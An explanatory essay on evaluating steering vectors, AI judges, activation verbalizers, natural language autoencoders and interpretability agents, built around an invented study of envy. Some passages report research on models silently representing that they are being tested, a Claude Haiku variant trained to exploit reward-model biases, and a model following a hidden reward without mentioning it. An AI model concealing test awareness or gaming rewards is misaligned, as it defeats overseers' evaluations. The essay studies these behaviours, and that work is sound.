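| Answers behind the vector | Subject model, filtered by the judge | Through the instructions and the rubric |
| Activations on those answers | Subject model | Only through the answers |
| Choice of layer | Judge's scores | Through the rubric |
| Steered answers | Subject model | Only through the questions and v |
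| Final grades | Judge | Through the rubric |

Suppose the description leads the writer model to write theatrical envy, with characters who hiss at their rivals. The instructions include hissing, the vector v captures it, and text containing it scores well on the rubric. The high score shows that v reproduces what the instructions produced, but v may be unrelated to quieter forms of envy, such as that of a surgeon who quietly stops referring patients to a colleague.

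Held-out questions don't solve this problem. *Steering at the Source* (2026) tests its vectors on 20 questions not used to extract them, which guards against a vector that works only on its extraction questions. But if both sets of questions and the rubric came from the same trait description, they can all share its bias. *PERSONA* (2026), which uses a similar pipeline, varied the model that writes the contrasting instructions. The vectors worked with instructions from several models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's instructions produced the best ones. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on a single writer model, but this comparison doesn't test the trait descriptions.

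Some overlap is unavoidable because the rubric and the instructions have to concern the same trait, but they don't have to share wording or examples. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), the judge reads the same human-written description that was used to generate the contrasting prompts. The envy group could instead ask someone who hasn't seen the instructions to write the rubric from the group's definition, using examples from novels.

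### What AxBench scores

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared a dozen ways of making Google's Gemma 2 models write about a given concept. For each of 500 concepts, they had the models respond to ten general instructions. They used five of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other five to measure the result.

GPT-4o-mini grades each answer three times, with a score of 0, 1 or 2. The concept score (C) measures how well the answer incorporates the concept, the instruction score (I) whether it is on topic, and the fluency score (F) whether it reads naturally. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

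overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any of the three is 0

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and three scores of 1 give 1. A fluent, relevant answer without the concept gets 0. Wu and colleagues added the fluency score because a model could otherwise score well by producing disconnected words related to the concept and the instruction.

Prompting had the highest average, 0.894. The difference of means averaged 0.239, and SAE features averaged 0.165. An answer with no zero on any of the three scales gets at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most one SAE answer in six had no zeros.

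The concept names come from Neuronpedia, where GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o-mini wrote most of them to describe SAE features. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the positive training texts for the supervised methods and the prompts for the prompted baseline. So the names, much of the training data, the strongest baseline's prompts and the grades come largely from one company's models.

### When the name is wrong

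An incorrect feature name lowers the SAE's score but not the scores of the other methods. Suppose a feature makes stories envious, but its published name is "references to wealth". Given this name, the prompted model writes about wealth. The difference of means is computed from texts about wealth, so it also steers towards wealth. The SAE feature's direction was fixed before anyone named it, so it still produces envy, and the judge gives it a concept score of 0. If 40% of the names were wrong in this way, the SAE's average would fall by 40% even though the features still had strong effects.

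Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE result partly reflects the limits of automatic naming, which tends to favour single words over abstract themes. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by naming features without a language model. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, through the SAE and matched each feature with users' tags for the posts. A feature active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" got that name. On AxBench's scale, the features they selected came close to fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, but did worse than prompting.

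The new names don't explain the whole improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected which features to test, and these steered better than random features even under their old Neuronpedia names. Prompting also improved with the new names, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to write about than a typical Neuronpedia description. But the gap in concept scores between prompting and SAE steering mostly closed, as one would expect if bad names had been hiding real effects. The method did not work well on a Llama model.

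Sometimes a feature's name is reasonable but the judge misses the effect of steering. When Jørgensen and Hansen strengthened a feature named for ornithology, the model described Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches, and the judge gave the text a concept score of 0. A feature named "training" also got 0 after the model produced a picture of a house built out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth. The first score is defensible, because ornithology is the study of birds and the biography doesn't mention studying them. But a researcher who saw only the score would conclude that the feature had done nothing.

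### When a mention is enough

The opposite error makes steering look better than it is. A model steered with an "alcohol" feature was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. GPT-4o-mini gave the answer 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, an overall score of 1.5. The warning has nothing to do with the question, but under AxBench's rubric the concept score depends only on whether the concept is clearly present, "without regard for grammar or logical coherence". In the envy study, a story about a lighthouse that ends with "She envied him" might get full marks.

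*AutoLexSteer* (2026) instructs the judge not to reward a single mention of the target word and to look for a real shift in meaning. But the prompt also labels the two texts "Base Continuation" and "Steered Continuation", which reveals to the judge which one should contain the concept.

A loose judge can also distort the relation between steering strength and effect. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), a small Gemma model steered towards "evil" first produced words such as "cold" and "sad", which a larger Gemma model counted as evil. The measured presence of evil rose, dipped and rose again as the strength increased. These false positives are differential error because they depend on the steering strength, which the study varies. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), a model steered at a high strength gave an incoherent answer about whether it would accept being changed, and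 the judge still rated the answer as corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. The researchers therefore filter answers by fluency.

An ordinary average of concept and coherence scores can hide a complete failure on one of them. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* uses this average, with each score running from 0 to 100. If the concept is envy, gibberish full of envy words gets 50 (100 for concept, 0 for coherence), and so does a sensible answer that steering left unchanged (0 for concept, 100 for coherence). The harmonic mean gives both of them 0. Publishing the separate scores lets readers see which failure occurred.

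### How well judges agree with people

Published checks on steered text vary widely. For *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), three people checked 600 outputs that GPT-5-nano had labelled as understeered, successfully steered or oversteered. The kappa between GPT-5-nano's labels and the human labels was 0.83, compared with 0.74 between GPT-5-nano's labels and those of the stronger GPT-5.5, so agreement between the two models would have been a poor substitute for the human check. The paper illustrates the labels with the concept "contains emojis", which is much easier to judge than a concept like envy.

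*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports 82% agreement between a language model judge and three annotators on whether a steered text showed a reasoning strategy more clearly than its unsteered counterpart. Agreement ranged from 75% for planning to 85% for two other strategies, but with 40 texts per strategy, the gap is only four texts. *MetaSteer* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings of 50 outputs with one person's and found an intraclass correlation of about 0.70.

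In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a judge matched a human annotator who followed the same instructions 94% of the time. This is a fair test of whether the judge applies the instructions as a person would, but if the instructions count every mention of the concept as a success, the judge and the annotator will make the same mistake. At least some human raters should receive only the definition of the concept.

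Some effects are too small for a judge to detect by scoring one answer at a time. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, steered answers about climate policy towards values such as social justice, and found that scoring each answer separately missed the shifts in emphasis. They therefore had the judge compare each steered answer with an unsteered one and pick the one that put more emphasis on a given value. With their best method, the judge picked the steered answer for the intended value 56.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

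Pan and colleagues also asked the judge about the values they had not steered towards. If the steered answer seems to contain more of everything, it may just be more opinionated. They subtract this spillover from the effect on the target:

net effect = P(judge prefers steered text on the target value) − average P(same, on the other values)

Their correction for overlapping vectors raised the net effect from 5.9 to 14.0 points. The target rate rose by only 1.6 points, while the average for the other values fell by 6.5. Measuring only the target rate would have missed most of the change.

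A judge can agree with human raters overall and still make errors that favour one condition. Jørgensen and Hansen looked for a bias towards particular steering methods in a small trial with Danish students. The students rated some aspects more generously than GPT-4o-mini did. The trial showed no clear evidence of a bias towards particular methods, though a larger one might.

### Controls for the judge

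The envy group can mix several kinds of stories with the steered ones and have the judge grade them all in random order, without labels.

| Stories in the mix | What a high envy score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | The rubric is loose, or the story prompts invite envy |
| Steered with a random vector of the same length | Any disturbance raises the score |
| Steered with a vector for grief | The judge takes unhappiness for envy |
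| Unsteered, with "She envied him" pasted in | The judge rewards mentions |
| Unsteered, but with a request for envy in the prompt | The subject model can write envy and the judge can recognise it |

Random vectors are the most common of these controls. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a vector for analogies raised a combined quality score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of equal length left it unchanged. This rules out a general effect of disturbing the model, but the vector could still represent something close to the intended concept rather than the concept itself, so the group also needs the grief vector.

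The prompted stories mainly calibrate the judge. Steering with a feature that represents envy can still work less well than asking the model for envious stories, since developers train models to follow instructions. But if the judge gives even the prompted stories low scores, a low score for the steered ones is only weak evidence that the feature doesn't represent envy.

Even without labels on the texts, a judge may notice which ones were steered, because strong steering damages the prose. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore compared the intended vectors with three controls: random vectors of equal length, vectors computed after shuffling the labels, and vectors that shift the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The third control comes closest to matching the damage done by the intended vectors. The intended vectors had substantially larger effects than all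 three controls.

To detect a wrong name, a reader who hasn't been told the name should first read steered and unsteered stories and describe how they differ. If the reader answers "more people complaining about money", the group can revise the name and test it on new stories.

### Outcomes that need no judge

Raj measured the main effect without grading any text. The subject model chose between two answers, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores (logits) that the model assigns to the two answers, the probability of the first is

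π = e^(z⁺) / (e^(z⁺) + e^(z⁻))

Suppose a violinist's desk partner gets the solo, and the model has to choose between "It should have been mine" and "I'm glad for her". If the scores are 1.0 and 2.0 without steering, π is 0.27. If steering raises the first score to 2.5 and leaves the second unchanged, π rises to 0.62. The group averages this change over many items and alternates which answer comes first, so that a preference for the letter A isn't mistaken for envy.

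Raj used separate items to build the vectors, to choose the layer and strength, and to test the result. Across four models and seven behaviours, effects on the selection items closely predicted effects on the test items, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Effects on freely written text were less consistent. With multiple-choice items, the judgement is made earlier, when someone writes the two answers. In this study, language models had written the items for sycophancy and several other behaviours. For envy, people should write the items, or at least check them.

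Tests with answer keys can also measure the damage that steering does. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods and baselines. GPT-4o-mini graded how strongly the text expressed the concept, and standard tests of knowledge and mathematics measured some of the side effects. One recent steering method beat prompting on AxBench's overall score. But when Yang and colleagues counted a wider set of side effects, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompted baseline without also doing more damage.

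A program can measure fluency by how well the unsteered model predicts the steered text, as in *Steering at the Source*. This catches garbled sentences but can miss text that repeats itself, because a word that has already appeared forty times is easy to predict. Counting repeated phrases detects this repetition.

The group could also measure envy through behaviour. The subject model plays a musician who has won a small prize while a rival has won a larger one, and it may give up some of its own money to reduce the rival's. A program reads the amount it gives up. Spite or a sense of unfairness could produce the same choice, so the group needs a second version in which the rival's prize is no larger than the musician's. If steering raises the amount equally in both versions, the vector probably makes the character hostile rather than envious.

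## Models that read activations or run the experiments themselves

Each of these tests starts from a person's hypothesis, such as that a vector makes a character hostile rather than envious. Researchers now also use language models to generate the hypotheses. A verbalizer is a language model that receives the subject model's activations and describes them in words, without a list of concepts to choose from. An interpretability agent chooses experiments, runs them on the subject model and writes a conclusion. Either can produce a convincing account of a network's internals from information learned in training about the texts or the field, rather than from the activations or experimental results.

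### What the text alone would give

Suppose the subject model reads "Clara heard that her desk partner had the solo", and a verbalizer describes the activations as "envy of a colleague". The subject model may well represent envy, but the activations also contain information about the sentence itself, so the verbalizer could have recovered the sentence and guessed envy from it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether verbalizers provide anything that researchers couldn't get by prompting a model with the text.

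The experiments tested two methods that use a second model, the verbalizer, to interpret the subject model's activations. Patchscopes needs no training. It takes the activation at the last token of the input and inserts it into the verbalizer while the verbalizer reads a prompt such as "The official currency of". LIT (Latent Interpretation Tuning) first trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations, and gives it the activations of every token at one layer. In the main experiments, the verbalizer started as a copy of the subject model. The questions were about simple facts connected with the input, such as a country's currency or the company behind a product.

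The input-only baseline is the same model given the text and question but no activations. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of question for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | What the answering model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations of all tokens | 0.64 |
| Patchscopes | Activation of the last token | 0.38 |
| Input-only baseline | The text | 0.64 |
| Inversion | Text rebuilt from the activations | 0.64 |

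LIT did better than the baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and worse on dishes' countries of origin (0.45 against 0.58). With Ministral, another eight-billion-parameter model, the baseline averaged 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. Patchscopes is also unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the same Llama experiment in a different order, its average rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which Li and colleagues trained a model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild the input text from the activations at layer 15. The model recovered the text almost word for word when it had the activations of all tokens. When it had only one activation, it kept the structure but got details wrong, turning "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into a move to the Emirates Stadium in 2005. An ordinary Llama given the nearly perfect reconstructions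 answered as many questions as LIT did.

This shows that a verbalizer could get the same score as LIT by rebuilding the sentence and answering from memory, though it doesn't prove that LIT works that way. The score is therefore not evidence that LIT does anything more.

The wording and format of a good description can also come from a source other than the activation. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter, f(h) = αh + b, that prepares an activation h for the model to describe. The vector b is the same for every activation, yet it accounted for about 85% of the improvement in predicting feature labels. The activation does supply the specific content. A larger adapter raised the share of Wikipedia topics the model identified correctly from about 1% to 94%. But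 those activations came from prompts of the form "Tell me about [topic]", so the topics could also have been identified by reading the prompts.

### Teaching the two models different facts

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the subject model on biographies of 72 invented people. In the first version, the facts fit the names. For example, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, the facts are shuffled, so he comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, both the names and the facts are made up, such as Thexyx Wyryx, who comes from Lumina. The subject model then read "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbalizer had to give his country of origin.

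| Facts taught to the subject model | Input-only baseline | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT doubled the baseline's score on the first version, which on its own would suggest that the method works. But when LIT read the model that had learned the shuffled facts, it gave the country the model had been taught 3% of the time and the country that fits the name 94% of the time. On the fantasy facts, every method scored zero for every attribute, although the subject model got 86% of the countries right when prompted directly.

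This argument has a gap, because a model can store a fact without representing it in the activations that researchers read. In a follow-up with more fantasy people, the subject model could recall 91% of their favourite foods, but a probe on its activations for "My name is ..." found only 38%, with at most ten foods to choose from. A verbalizer can't read a fact from activations that don't represent it. The model with the shuffled facts may also still represent "Mohammad Aziz" as a Pakistani name, from its original training. "Pakistan" would then be a fair description of the activation but a wrong prediction of the model's answer.

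Another experiment avoids this objection. Li and colleagues taught the fantasy facts to the verbalizer instead of the subject model, so an accurate reading should have scored zero. LIT answered 27% of the questions correctly on average, with a range of 12% to 45% across attributes. When both models had learned such facts, it averaged 24%. Guessing among ten answers explains part of both averages, but invented answers such as Lumina can't have come from a subject model that had never encountered them.

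The answer can also come from the wording of the question. When a prompt contained a false claim about the currency in a sentence about a New Zealand coin, LIT's answer was that the currency "is indeed the Shekel".

The advice to choose a labelling model from another family is hard to follow with verbalizers, because a verbalizer from another family has to learn to read activations unlike its own. Ministral, trained to read Llama's activations, answered between 0% and 20% of the factual questions, while Llama answered 41% to 84%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that better training might help.

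A verbalizer that resembles the subject model can also miss some of that model's traits. In a LessWrong post, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues describe tests of activation oracles, which are verbalizers trained to answer any question about activations. They built one oracle on a small model with a fixation on Italian food and another on a model with a fixation on military submarines. Each oracle mostly missed the fixation of the model it was built on, but detected the other model's fixation about as well as an oracle built on a neutral model did. They suspect that oracles learn during training to ignore whatever is present in every example. If so, a verbalizer that matches the subject model more closely may be less able to report the model's constant traits.

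### What a reconstruction guarantees

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions and no answer key. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for several of Anthropic's Claude models. An NLA has two modules, both made from copies of the subject model. The verbalizer V turns an activation h into a text of a few paragraphs, and the reconstructor R turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

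‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several texts for each activation, and those that lead to a closer reconstruction receive more reward. Researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation.

Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both modules on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Opus to read a text and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" where the text stops. This initial training gave a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The style of Claude's summaries persisted throughout, and the researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce biases they didn't study.

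A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the text is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this their main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. If the verbalizer writes "grief" for every activation that represents envy, and "envy" for every one that represents grief, the reconstructor learns to translate both words back, and the loss is as low as if both words had been right.

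A complete swap is unlikely after the warm start, because both modules begin with the ordinary meanings of words. Smaller errors are common. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's output included the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. This detail still points the reconstructor to the right subject. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from the verbalizer's outputs, removing true claims hurt the reconstruction most, followed by false claims on a related subject and then unrelated false claims.

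Training can also improve reconstruction without making the descriptions more accurate. The share of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tracked NLAs for Qwen3-8B over 500 training steps. Scores on every test improved in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written and how the model solved mathematics problems.

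A similar system by Chalnev shows the same difference. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the system's descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore proposes judging each claim in a description separately instead of giving the whole text one score.

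Bazzani and Mossing had a judge directly reward true claims throughout training, and the verbalizer's texts made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For a page about Korean classes at Cornell, the ordinary verbalizer wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the judge wrote of a "likely university setting". Fifty steps of the same reward at the end of training made claims more accurate with little added vagueness.

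### Anthropic's tests of its own method

The two modules might develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information is in the meaning of the text, not its exact wording. This test wouldn't catch the swap of grief and envy, because the reconstructing module would treat "sorrow" the same way it treats "grief".

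Editing a description tests its words more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered with the difference:

Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

About half the time, the model then completed the couplet with a mouse or a house. In a second case, Opus was asked for an odd number, but its system prompt stated a reward for even ones. It chose even numbers without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector did. This is better evidence than the couplet because the edit didn't name the new output. But the effect is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the setup on Anthropic's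 public interface.

They also used NLAs to look for cases in which Opus represents that it is being tested but doesn't say so. They sampled 50 tokens per transcript and flagged it if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the method flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

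A reader given only the input might produce much of this pattern, because the text of an evaluation can reveal that it is one. Some descriptions named the benchmark, and the only two flags among 50 ordinary coding sessions came from conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that the verbalizer sees a single activation, so it has less to infer from than a reader of the whole transcript. Their steering experiment is more convincing. With the prompts unchanged, the rate rose when they added a vector for being tested to the activations and fell when they subtracted it. They treat the rate only as a relative measure, because on one evaluation it was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly said it was being tested.

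In an auditing exercise, an agent had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Haiku's trainers had used documents about a fictional Oxford study to teach it to exploit supposed biases in the models that score its answers. Agents with an NLA could find this cause without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. But the NLA started from the altered Haiku, so the verbalizer's weights already contained knowledge of the study. The result therefore doesn't show whether the verbalizer's descriptions came from the activations or from its own weights.

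For an auditor who only needs a lead, the difference may not matter. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated but the answer had not, and they found such examples in the training files. Because they could check the files directly, they needed the descriptions only to suggest where to look.

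The researchers report that the verbalizer invents details, sometimes quotes the input, and could in principle infer things that the activation doesn't contain. They also found that its prose gets worse with training. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to use it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Results that go beyond the text

Bazzani and Mossing found that a verbalizer did better than an input-only baseline. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, giving it either the text or NLA descriptions of its own activations on the text. They used 32 phrasings of the prompts, and Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for nearly all of them.

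So the descriptions contained something that Qwen couldn't or wouldn't report from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the information was in the text. The verbalizer had also been trained on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have taught it to mention such things. A copy of Qwen trained on the same summaries and then given the plain text would be a fairer baseline.

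Secret words are a cleaner case because the text needn't contain them. Researchers fine-tune a "Taboo" model to give hints about one word without saying it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the original model's activations from the Taboo model's and has an NLA describe the difference. For most of the models, the description revealed the word. The verbalizer has learned the concept of a ship, but not that this model is hiding the word "ship". These results are consistent with those of Li and colleagues if a verbalizer can read a strong signal for a familiar concept but not an arbitrary fact about an unfamiliar person.

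Explaining behaviour is harder than detecting a word. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help predict whether editing a prompt will change a model's behaviour. None of the three tools improved on a predictor given only the transcript. The NLA's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases where the edit changed the behaviour. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but the reader had to infer that one led to the other.

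### Agents that choose their experiments

An agent can run a test and find that it was wrong, so its conclusions should be easier to trust than a description. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits that people had already analysed. A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The best-known circuit, for indirect object identification (IOI), completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

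For each component, the agent received 20 prompts and some initial results. It could look at which tokens a head attends to, which words its output favours, and what happens when that output is replaced with the head's output on another prompt. In each round it read the results, wrote down several hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 matched each description to one in the published study.

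The agent's descriptions came fairly close to the published accounts but didn't consistently match them. The same was true of a simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and described the component in one pass. Although the agent chose its own experiments, it didn't consistently score higher than the simpler system. Haklay and colleagues point out that these scores depend only on the final answer, and the agent did test its ideas on new kinds of sentence, which the simpler system couldn't do.

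The matching task is also easy in places. One circuit, which compares years, has only two published groups: all eight attention heads and all four components of another type. Sorting the components by type reproduces this grouping exactly, without any experiment or explanation of what the components do.

A published account can be doubtful. An earlier study of the IOI circuit in Pythia-160M describes head 2.6 (layer 2, head 6) as a "previous-token" head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in 42% of them. That is far more than for a head without this tendency, but hardly enough to justify the name. An agent scored against the published account would lose points for correctly reporting the exceptions.

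### Findings the agent already knew

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any tools. Claude listed the types of head with their layer and head numbers, nearly all correctly. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall parts of the published analysis. During the experiments Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the original terms, so nobody reading the agent's reports would have noticed that it could recall the circuit. One description by the simpler system contained "name mover", the original study's term for heads that copy a name to the output.

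Claude didn't recognise the circuit for entity tracking, which completes sentences such as "Box Z contains the", but it still guessed a procedure much like the published one. There are few sensible ways to look up what is in a box, and the evaluation gives a good guess the same score as a discovery.

To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, the researchers corrupted the results for the IOI circuit:

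(1 − α) × real results + α × the same results in random order

Accuracy hardly changed up to α = 0.7 and clearly fell above that. If Claude had only recited the paper, noise would have made little difference at any level. Accuracy may have held up to 0.7 because Claude fell back on memory, or because the real pattern was still visible at 30% of its strength. The test also doesn't measure how much memory helps when the results are clean, as they normally are, and when remembering the answer may reduce the evidence Claude needs to recognise it.

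### Swapping components with the same description

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs neither a published answer nor a judge. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. A head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (KQ) and another that determines what it passes on (OV). The researchers swapped each set separately and measured how far the prediction for the next token moved:

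distance = ½ (√JSD after the KQ swap + √JSD after the OV swap)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads of the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 has a silhouette score of 0.33. A head with a negative score behaves more like another group than its own. The table gives the average silhouette score for five circuits.

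| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping everywhere, but the published groups are usually more coherent. This gives the human accounts some support that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The scores also reveal a weakness in the account of coloured objects, where the published groups score close to zero. Results varied a lot between runs, and on acronyms the best run of each system reached 0.30, well above the published 0.16. Researchers can use the score to choose among runs, but doing so inflates the score of the chosen run.

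The test scores only how the agent groups heads, so an agent that correctly groups three heads but describes all three wrongly gets the same score as one that describes them correctly. Two heads that barely affect the output will also look alike, whatever they do, because swapping them barely changes it. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

### Checks to ask for

In the invented envy study, an agent investigates one of the 50 features, and the group might add a verbalizer to describe the activations on its passages. A reader should first look for an input-only baseline for each. The verbalizer's baseline is a model of the same kind, with the same training on questions, that reads the passage instead of the activations. The agent's baseline is the same model, given the prompts and the feature's number but no experimental results. If the verbalizer and its baseline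 both return "envy of a colleague", the group has learned what the passage is about. Passages on which the two disagree are more useful, provided the group then tests which answer predicts the subject model's behaviour.

The group can also give the subject model knowledge that the verbalizer lacks. For example, it could fine-tune a copy of the subject model on stories in which an invented character, Orla Venn, envies her cousin, and then have the verbalizer read the activations on "My name is Orla Venn". It should first use a probe to confirm that the activations contain the fact, because otherwise the verbalizer may fail only because the fact isn't there. It should also run the same verbalizer on the model without this fine-tuning, where any mention of envy must come from the verbalizer or the question. The opposite risk is that a verbalizer overlooks what it shares with the subject model.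 To check for this, the group should run the test that Fornasiere and colleagues recommend, with an oracle built on the subject model itself.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends running a verbalizer several times to estimate its uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims which recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true. A consistent answer can still be wrong, as with repeated labelling runs.

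Agents need targets that nobody has published, such as a feature from an SAE the group trained itself, rather than a well-known circuit in GPT-2. Before the first experiment, the group should have the agent's model and the judge predict the results, and save the predictions. It can also give the agent results from a different feature, labeled with the original feature's number. If the agent still reaches the same conclusion, such as "resentment of a rival's success", the conclusion didn't come from the results.

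Finally, the agent's conclusion must be tested against the subject model's activations. If the agent concludes that a feature represents envy rather than jealousy, it should write down where it expects the feature to activate in 40 new sentences, some about a colleague's promotion and some about a jealous husband. A program can then compare these predictions with the actual activations, so the result doesn't depend on whether a judge finds the agent's report convincing.

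## Checking the labels against people and correcting the result

A program can check an agent's predictions against activations, but activations can't show whether a passage is really about envy. In the two-group example, the labelling model finds envy in 55% of the passages about possessions and 45% of those about talent. Only human readers can determine whether this gap comes from a real difference between the passages or from differences in the model's errors. Nobody will read all 20,000 passages, but a person can read 400 in about seven hours at a minute each. If those 400 are well chosen, they are enough to expose the bias and remove most of it.

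### Drawing the sample

1. Split the passages by the attribute under study and draw 200 at random from each group. Without the split, a rare group gets too few: if one passage in 20 were about possessions, a plain random sample of 400 would contain about 20 of them. In a steering study, the two groups are the steered and the unsteered stories.

2. Resist sending people only the passages on which the model was unsure. The corrections below need every passage to have a known chance of selection above zero. Unequal chances are fine if the group records them and weights the labels accordingly. Baumann and colleagues tried two ways of concentrating on doubtful texts, and found that they mattered little compared with how researchers used the labels afterwards.

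3. Give the raters the definition and the passages in random order, without the model's labels or the hypothesis. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, had three experts judge descriptions of SAE features. One of them read a summary of the models' descriptions before the texts themselves, and later reversed three labels. The two who read the texts first showed no such effect. Three people are not much of an experiment, but hiding the model's answer costs nothing.

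4. Have at least two people label each passage independently, and save their labels before they discuss anything.

5. Count the four combinations of human and model label in each group. With the error rates from the example, the expected counts are these.

| | Possessions | Talent |
|---|---|---|
| People yes, model yes | 95 | 85 |
| People yes, model no | 5 | 15 |
| People no, model yes | 15 | 5 |
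| People no, model no | 85 | 95 |

### What one agreement figure hides

Most papers would summarise this table with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_e = h·m + (1 − h)(1 − m)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, h is the share of passages that people label envious, and m is the share that the model labels envious. As before, kappa is 0.80 in each group, and it is also 0.80 across all 400 passages. This counts as "substantial" agreement by a common convention, which Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, a critique of labelling practice in education research.

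Kappa doesn't reveal the problem because it counts missed cases and false alarms alike. The model overestimates the share of envious passages by five percentage points for possessions and underestimates it by five points for talent. These biases differ by ten points, with a standard error of 3.1, so a sample of this size will usually reveal the difference. With 50 passages per group, the standard error doubles, and the researchers would miss the bias more often than not.

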